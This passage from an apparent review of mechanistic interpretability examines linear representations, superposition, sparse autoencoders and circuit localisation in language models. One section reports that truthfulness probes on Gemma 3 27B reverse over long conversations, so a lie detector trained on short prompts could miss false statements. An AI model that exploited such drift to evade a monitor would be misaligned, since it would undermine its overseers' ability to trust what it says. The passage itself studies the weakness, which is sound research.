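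Many of these directions also work for steering. In 2023 Turner and colleagues made the output of several models more positive or less toxic by adding a single vector. Both probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model the best layer was the fifteenth. This fits poorly with the theory of linear representation, because its best-known theorems concern the last layer, where researchers have found nonlinear representations more often than elsewhere.

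Successful steering with one vector does not show that a feature has only one dimension, because if a feature occupies a plane, adding any vector that lies in the plane will still change it. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which refusal and truthfulness, two standard examples of single directions, needed several dimensions. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, cite studies in which steering made text less fluent or less varied, or changed behaviour it was not meant to change. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are single directions, is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It accepts that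 a single direction can approximate some features and that, within limits, steering further along it has a larger effect.

### Circles and helices

The best-known counterexamples to the strong version are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. A place's latitude and longitude, for example, could be two separate features, so the researchers call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together.

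Their search grouped similar directions from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay around a circle in the right order in one group, and the months did in another. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the same kind of question about months, Mistral 7B answered 125 of 144 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143.

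To test whether the models used the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation at the word "Monday" with an average activation plus the point on the circle for another day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a prompt about that other day, so the circle carried nearly all the information about the day that the models used. GPT-2 also has the circle but could not do the task, answering only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly.

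Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. They describe the activation for a number $a$ as a generalized helix:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^\top$$

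$C$ is a fixed matrix, and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with the number. The other entries trace circles, so the position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit and the position on the period-2 circle distinguishes odd from even.

To test the helix formula by activation patching, they ran the model with a wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the formula's value for the right one, and measured how much the score of the correct sum rose. Copying the real activation raised the score by 8.34, and the helix, which uses nine numbers, raised it by 7.21. The nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. On three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so these models probably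 represent numbers in other ways too.

### In what sense a circle is linear

Engels and colleagues themselves accept that their circles are linear in the wider sense, which allows a feature to have several dimensions. They write the activation as

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

where each $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers and the fixed matrix $V_i$ places it in a subspace of activation space. If each list has only one entry, this is the ordinary formula with one direction per feature. For the days of the week, with $k$ running from 0 to 6, the list has two entries:

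$$f = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

The network still adds the feature to all the others, and two linear probes can read its coordinates. A linear probe can also recognise a single day, because the dot product with the direction for Wednesday is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the other days. Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 therefore separates Wednesday from the rest, so a successful probe for a single day does not rule out a circular representation.

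The helix is linear in the same sense, since its formula is a fixed matrix multiplied by nine numbers. But this reply to the counterexamples weakens the hypothesis. Any set of activations lies in some subspace if the subspace is large enough, so the broader version is informative only if the number of dimensions is small. Nine of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions is a substantial restriction, but there is no agreed limit.

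### A code that uses size instead of direction

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives one counterexample that holds up. They trained gated recurrent units to read a sequence of up to nine symbols and then repeat it. A gated recurrent unit is an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and has to keep everything it has read in a single vector. The smallest networks stored every position in the same directions but at different sizes.

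Decimal digits work in a similar way. The number 3.7 holds two digits on one line, with the second at a tenth of the scale of the first. A linear function that ignores the first digit must stay the same when the number rises by 1. It then can't change when the number rises by 0.1, so it can't read the second digit either. Reading the second digit requires identifying the first, subtracting it and looking at what remains. Allowing features to have more dimensions doesn't help, because all the positions share the same subspace.

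Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts of how the networks store a sequence. For each, they trained an intervention meant to change chosen symbols in the stored sequence, then counted how often the network correctly repeated the altered sequence.

| Size of the vector | Repeats the sequence correctly | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each neighbouring pair | Separate scale for each position |
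|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the scale-based account works. In the largest, each position has its own subspace, as the linear hypothesis predicts. Networks plausibly use separate subspaces when they have enough dimensions for what they store, and share them otherwise. Large language models have far more dimensions but also far more to store, so the experiment does not show which case applies to them.

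Even this code is partly linear. The successful intervention changes a symbol by adding the difference between two vectors, scaled for the position, so the network stores the sequence roughly as a sum. The code does violate the assumption that a feature's direction is enough to identify it.

### Whether the model computes with the curve

A model can represent values in a circle without calculating by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does this with months of the year. When asked what month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. The addition takes place in layer 18, at the last token of the question, where the circle of months does not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25.

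To confirm this, they took the part of the activation that should hold the sum in the question about August and patched it into an unrelated addition problem. In more than 60 per cent of such experiments the model gave the predicted sum (14 for the August question) or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. The sum does have circular features, but their periods are 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary arithmetic, not 12. This is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's information about which day the question mentioned, because the circle can carry that information even if the model calculates in some other way.

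Wurgaft and colleagues make a stronger case for the curves. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each day of the week in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared steering along it with steering in a straight line. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the model's most likely answer through Tuesday and Wednesday, while steering in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly than straight-line distances with differences in the model's output probabilities (0.99 versus 0.89 for days, and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages).

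Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the weekday curve is continuous. They steered the same model around the ring in layer 2, which leaves many layers to process the change. The output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly between days. The effect of steering in layer 28 looked smoother, probably because little computation follows it.

They also tested whether the space between the days represents anything. Engels and colleagues had suggested that it represents the time of day, since "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time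 by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The gaps did not represent uncertainty about the day either. When the model gave two days equal confidence, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed on one day's spoke.

This result makes the circle look more like a set of ordinary linear features. Seven directions in one plane, with only one active at a time, would produce much the same activations as a single two-dimensional feature. The position along a spoke would then be the strength of an ordinary feature, but the order of the days around the circle would still need an explanation. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities. The model's sensitivity to weekday names as possible next words also explains some, but not all,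 of the stepwise pattern.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in a line on a curve in a low-dimensional space, and attention heads then transform that curve. A linear boundary separates the cases where the model breaks the line from those where it continues. The same computation therefore involves both a curved representation and a linear one.

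### Directions that change during a conversation

The evidence so far concerns the shape of a feature at one moment. Steering and monitoring also depend on a direction keeping its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They collected yes-or-no questions and trained a linear probe to distinguish activations at a factual answer from those at a non-factual one. They then measured the margin between the two kinds of answer at different points in a conversation:

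$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. A negative margin means the probe scores the non-factual answers higher.

A short prompt declaring it "opposite day" made the margin negative. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it on examples with and without that prompt to make it separate facts from expected behaviour. They then replayed a conversation in which the model gradually claims to be conscious, and another in which it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

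The model's accuracy also fell, from 78 per cent to zero on the questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. The change was smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and slight in the 4-billion one.

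These results are compatible with a linear representation, because the two kinds of answer can remain well separated along the same direction after they have swapped sides. The direction may always have represented what the character the model is playing would assert, rather than facts. On this view, the direction is stable and the researchers mislabeled it. Whether or not this interpretation is right, a lie detector trained on short prompts could fail to flag false statements later in a conversation.

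The evidence covers few conversations, and for a second model, Qwen3 14B, it includes only the opposite-day result. The probes use activations from after the answer, so they do not show that the direction caused the answer. In separate experiments, steering along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation.

### What the positive results prove

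A linear probe in a space of 4,096 dimensions can fit any assignment of yes and no labels to 4,097 points, unless the points are specially arranged. A perfect score on the training examples may therefore be no evidence of linear representation. Accuracy on new examples is more informative, especially when compared with that of the same probe on an untrained network or on shuffled labels. The Othello result passes this kind of test, with 99.6 per cent accuracy against 37 per cent for the control.

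Linear probes can also fail on trained networks. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text. All of the networks learned number vectors with strong periodic patterns, with periods 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the remainder when a number is divided by 10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The transformer scored 85, and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored about 0. The LSTM's periodic pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but other variation between the numbers obscured it. Published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters scored almost perfectly on the same kind of test. Linear readability therefore varies between trained networks, and a periodic pattern is not enough to establish it.

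Near-orthogonality is much weaker evidence, since the cosine between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. High similarity is more informative. A cosine of 0.5 between truth directions estimated from two separate sets of statements is about thirty times the typical value for random vectors. But activations often share a large component, so the right comparison is with directions estimated from shuffled labels. For steering, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with train times, such a vector changed the predicted hour by less than 0.03.

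These controls can show that one feature is linear in one setting, but not how many features are linear. Lee and colleagues count eleven papers with supporting examples and six with counterexamples. That ratio is weak evidence about networks in general, because researchers chose features that had names and labels, and most used tools that detect only directions. Engels and colleagues searched less selectively, ranking 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 by how irreducible they appeared. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Engels and colleagues could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, and they do not know whether multi-dimensional features are rare or their method misses them.

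## Sparsity: the case for rarely active features, and tests of the dictionaries built on it

Interpretability researchers use "sparse" in at least four senses. The assumption on Simon and colleagues' list is that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. Other researchers mean that few features are active at once, that most of a network's weights are zero, or that a circuit has few components.

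None of these properties guarantees another. If a network had a million features, each active on one input in a thousand, about a thousand would be active at once, which is more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Few features would be active at once in a network that had only five, even if all five were active on every input. Detecting a rare feature may take thousands of non-zero weights, and a circuit of only three attention heads may matter for every token. Ordinary language models have hardly any weights that are exactly zero, although researchers can train transformers in which most are.

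### Why rare features can share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument for sparse features. It starts by observing that most properties are absent most of the time. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. A network with more useful features than dimensions can give several features overlapping directions, and rare features will seldom interfere with each other because they are seldom active together.

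The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise inactive (0). The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so it keeps only their difference. It reads the first feature by applying ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second by reversing the sign and then applying ReLU.

| Active features | Stored number | Reading | Squared error | Probability |
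|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | $p^2$ |

The expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network stores only the first feature and always reads the second as 0, the expected error is $p$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002, and dropping a feature gives 0.01, which is fifty times as large. Always guessing the average for the dropped feature would reduce that error only to 0.0099.

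Without the ReLU, the second feature would read as −1 whenever only the first is active, and the expected error would rise to $2p$, which is worse than dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

All of the error comes from inputs on which both features are active. Two features that are each active on 40 per cent of inputs, but never together, could share the dimension without error, while two rare features that always appear together would produce an error of $2p$. The argument therefore requires that features are seldom active together, and rarity ensures this only if the features are roughly independent.

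The full toy model has $n$ features and $d$ dimensions:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths of the features, the columns of $W$ are their directions, and training reduces the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the model stores only the two most important features if all five are always active. As the features become rarer, it stores four as two opposite pairs, and then all five as the corners of a pentagon. With two features and one dimension, *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that the model switches abruptly, as rarity and importance vary, between ignoring the extra feature, storing both features in the dimension, and giving the extra feature the dimension to itself.

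Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models the features divided into two groups, although nothing distinguished them beforehand. Some had directions of substantial length, while others had almost none and were effectively missing. Even these models stored more features than they had dimensions. Above a critical width, the model represented every feature. If $k$ is the average number active at once, this width is roughly

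$$d^* \sim k \log\frac{n}{k}$$

up to a constant factor. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the right-hand side is about 265.

The formula comes from comparing two errors. Ignoring a feature causes an error proportional to $k/n$, whatever the width. Storing it causes an error proportional to $k^2 \log(n/k)/(nd)$, which falls as the model gets wider. The two errors are about equal at the critical width. In wider models, doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the error. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the model stored the most frequent ones first. Rarity thus reduces the error from storing features together, but also the error from leaving them out.

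In both studies the experimenters generated sparse features and observed superposition. The results show what an efficient network would do with sparse features, but not whether the features of a language model are sparse. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which this happened even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

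### How many features fit if linear probes must read them

Sparsity is also tied to linear readability. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* measures how many more dimensions a network needs if linear probes must read its features. Suppose that at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once, and that a decoder must recover the strength of every feature to within an error $\varepsilon$ on every such input. If the decoder may be nonlinear, about $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions are enough, by a classical result from signal processing. With linear probes, and an $\varepsilon$ that is not too small, the number of dimensions required lies between

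$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k^2 \log n$$

up to constants that depend on $\varepsilon$.

The bound contains $k^2$ because a probe must work even in the worst case, when interference from all $k$ active features shifts its reading in the same direction. Each feature can then contribute at most about $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must be at least about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. The factor $\log n$ accounts for pairs with larger overlaps. Guo and colleagues found a critical width that grows roughly in proportion to $k$ rather than $k^2$ because they measured average error, and much of the interference cancels on average. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe does not avoid the theorem's limit.

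The number of dimensions a network needs grows only logarithmically with its total number of features, so it can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions. But doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. So if a network has far more features than dimensions, and linear probes can read all of them accurately, few features can be active at once. The theorem does not limit how often any one feature is active, and a feature that is always on counts as one of the $k$ active features.

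### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers may be able to recover the list from many such vectors. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to neuroscience. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums, and the components resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

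A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two layers:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. The entries are called latents. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and these columns form the dictionary. Researchers often call the latents "features", but a latent belongs to the tool and may or may not match anything that the network uses. In the standard version, training minimises

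$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number stays the same under small changes, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Penalising strength makes the SAE systematically underestimate the latents' strengths. For example, if the true strength is 1, $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$.

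Newer designs avoid this. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

These designs control how many latents are active at once, and dividing that number by the total number of latents gives the average latent's activation rate. If an SAE has 16,384 latents and at most 64 can be active on each token, the average latent is active on at most about 0.39 per cent of tokens, whichever network the SAE is trained on. The low activation rates of SAE latents are therefore not evidence that the network's own features are rarely active.

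### Why the sparsest description can be wrong

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as the direction $(1, 0)$ and "is the word *short*" as $(0, 1)$. The word "short" has both properties, so its activation is $(1, 1)$. A dictionary with the two true directions needs two latents of strength 1 to reproduce it, for a total strength of 2. If the diagonal direction replaces the second one, a single latent of strength $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) reproduces "short" exactly, and the first latent still handles every other word that starts with S. The second dictionary has a lower loss, even though its diagonal direction doesn't match either of the network's.

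In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "starts with S" that doesn't activate on "short". A related problem is feature splitting, in which a latent for "bank" may divide into one for investment banks and one for river banks as researchers enlarge the dictionary. The loss doesn't determine which dictionary size matches the network.

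Mathematicians have proved that the true dictionary can be recovered if its directions overlap only slightly, but Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models. The uniqueness proof in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* requires features to occur in enough combinations. Nested properties can violate this condition, since the property of being the word "short", for example, never occurs without the property of starting with "s".

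Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the problem is more general. They assume that the network's features are linear, and so rare that one can study them one at a time. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, reconstruction is perfect exactly when

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,w_i) = w_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

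This gives one vector equation for each feature. With more latents than features, there are many solutions, and in some of them no latent matches any feature.

Training can also settle on a solution that reconstructs poorly when a perfect one exists. In an example from the paper, two features have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the SAE has two latents, of which only the stronger may be active. Using one latent for each feature would reconstruct both perfectly. But if the first latent responds equally to both features and has the dictionary direction $(½, ½)$, while the second never responds, the SAE returns $(½, ½)$ for either feature. Adjusting the encoder alone or the dictionary alone cannot reduce this error, and the unused latent receives no gradient that would bring it into use.

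Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for every way an encoder can divide the features among latents, as long as some latent gets two or more. These points are partial minima, meaning that changing the encoder and the dictionary together might still reduce the error, so the theorem does not establish how often training ends at one. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting unused latents lowered the final loss, as one would expect if some runs get stuck.

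Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. On synthetic data, a TopK SAE with anchoring recovered 87.6 per cent of the features that were not anchored, up from 84.9 per cent without it. The gain is modest, and the method requires some known features, whereas researchers mostly use SAEs to find unknown ones.

### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so its settings matched the data.

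When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. As in the toy model, leaving out a rare feature adds little reconstruction error. Missing these features is a serious weakness when the goal is to find a rare but dangerous behaviour inside a model.

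Crowding may make this test unusually hard, but it can't fully explain the results, because TopK's near-perfect recovery shows that the data with equal frequencies contained enough information to find the true directions. With 20 active features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the interference with any other feature's reading is typically about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, compared with a real signal of 1. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma-2-2B, it would be 0.26. When Tang and colleagues placed 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a much less crowded space, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered about 84 per cent of them, nearly as many as TopK.

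These experiments are evidence against the fitting methods and against using explained variance to measure success, but they cannot be evidence against sparsity in networks because the artificial features were designed to be sparse.

### Trained dictionaries against partly random ones

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge its SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE would score if training could not freely adjust its directions or its activation patterns. They used layer 12 activations from Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one baseline, the dictionary directions were fixed at random values, drawn to match the overall spread of real activations. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's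 directions were fixed at random values.

To score interpretability, one language model writes a description of each latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The probing score measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

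The best baseline for each score came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores, as the BatchTopK results show.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
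| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across several layers, models and SAE types, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. The probing score is the least informative of the three, because a few of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance.

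The baseline that scored best on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting one. For two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical value is about 0.02. Training could therefore move every latent a long way towards something meaningful. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even so, if the scores measured the discovery of true features, an SAE whose directions must stay that close to random values should do much worse than one trained without that limit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict against SAEs.

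### Dictionaries that change between runs

If an SAE finds the network's real features, two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds should find the same ones. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents match.

To see which latents fail to reappear across training runs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at once. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most latents had matches either in nearly all of them or in almost none.

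Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for the lower activation rate. Stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. The unstable ones responded more often to superficial patterns, and the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, against 11 per cent for stable latents.

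The unstable directions differed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, just as many different pairs of axes describe the same plane equally well. A feature with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, would therefore produce different latents in different runs without any fault in the network. However, the shared region takes up about 60 per cent of the 768 dimensions, so a good deal of overlap between runs would occur by chance.

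This is the best reply to the objection about seeds. As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and initialised new SAEs with the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and had more stable latents. But agreement between runs does not prove that the latents are correct, because all the runs minimise the same loss. In the example of "short", every run could settle on the same wrong direction.

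SAEs also agree more when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, but only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched one in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Some published disagreements may therefore reflect short training. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data leads to the same dictionary only if the loss has a unique best solution (apart from the order of the latents) and training finds it. The work on absorption and spurious minima gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

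### Untrained networks

Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found interpretable SAE latents in transformers with random weights. These transformers have learned nothing, so a high interpretability score cannot show that an SAE has found something a network learned.

The result undermines the score more than it undermines sparsity. Even an untrained transformer gives each word its own random vector, and most words are rare. Its activations therefore contain sparse directions that correspond to words, and an SAE that finds them describes the activations correctly. This sparsity comes from the text, and a trained network may inherit much of its sparsity from the text too. Researchers need to compare the trained network with an untrained copy to find out how much sparsity training adds.

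### What would count against sparsity in the network

Reconstruction error is ambiguous evidence about whether a network has dense features. The trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B left about 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, which could contain dense features, nonlinear structure or features too rare for the SAEs to have learned. But SAEs left about 30 per cent unexplained on the artificial data, where every feature was sparse and linear, so an unexplained residual doesn't establish that a network has dense features. An SAE can't rule them out either, because they may lie in the part it fails to reconstruct.

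Latents that are active on a large share of inputs are more direct evidence. With the weakest penalty Ghosh and colleagues tried, a standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B had about 1,290 of its 16,384 latents active on each token, so the average latent was active on about 8 per cent of tokens. A slightly stronger penalty reduced the number to about 910, so the density depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Some of it may still reflect the model itself, because a model can use information that is relevant almost everywhere, such as the language of a text or the position of a word in it.

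If a dense latent reappears across seeds and under stricter sparsity limits, and removing its direction changes the model's behaviour on most inputs, the simplest explanation is that the network has a dense feature. If the latent instead splits into rarely active latents that together have the same effect, its density came from how the dictionary was fitted. One confirmed dense feature would refute the claim that all features are sparse, but the superposition argument would still hold for the others.

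Defenders of SAEs can accept some dense features and also drop the claim that each latent is a true feature. Barez and colleagues recommend treating an SAE's latents as one valid approximation among several. On this view, a group of latents may describe a meaningful region of the activation space even if no single latent means anything by itself. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label latents and steer with them one at a time, which assumes that each one is meaningful. They also tested the weaker claim about groups by letting a probe use the best five latents instead of one. The best partly random SAEs scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower than the trained ones.

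## Locality: whether behaviour can be traced to a few components

The best-known evidence for locality comes from GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the model's ability to identify indirect objects to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Later studies use much of their method, and some of the problems those studies report were already visible in the original experiments.

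### Finding a circuit head by head

Wang and colleagues used 15 templates to generate sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name (Mary) minus its score for the wrong one (John). Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

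Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with one that had the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name was the natural completion. To test a head, they replaced its output with its output on the paired sentence. In ordinary activation patching, this change spreads through every later component. They instead used path patching, which restricts the change to chosen routes. They began with the routes from a head to the output that do not pass through any other head. If patching these routes sharply lowers the logit difference, the head contributes directly to the answer.

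Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend mostly to the right name and copy what they attend to. Two others, the negative name movers, reduce the logit of the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference. Patching the paths into the name movers revealed four heads that make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, and patching the paths into those four revealed heads that detect the repetition. Together these heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

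If this account is right, the model should make more errors when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent.

How local the circuit is depends on the unit counted. It contains 18 per cent of the model's attention heads, but Wang and colleagues give the figure of 1.1 per cent, which counts combinations of a head and a token position. Their circuit also covers only attention heads, not MLP blocks. Removing any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore localises the attention heads' contribution to the task but not that of the MLP blocks.

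### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

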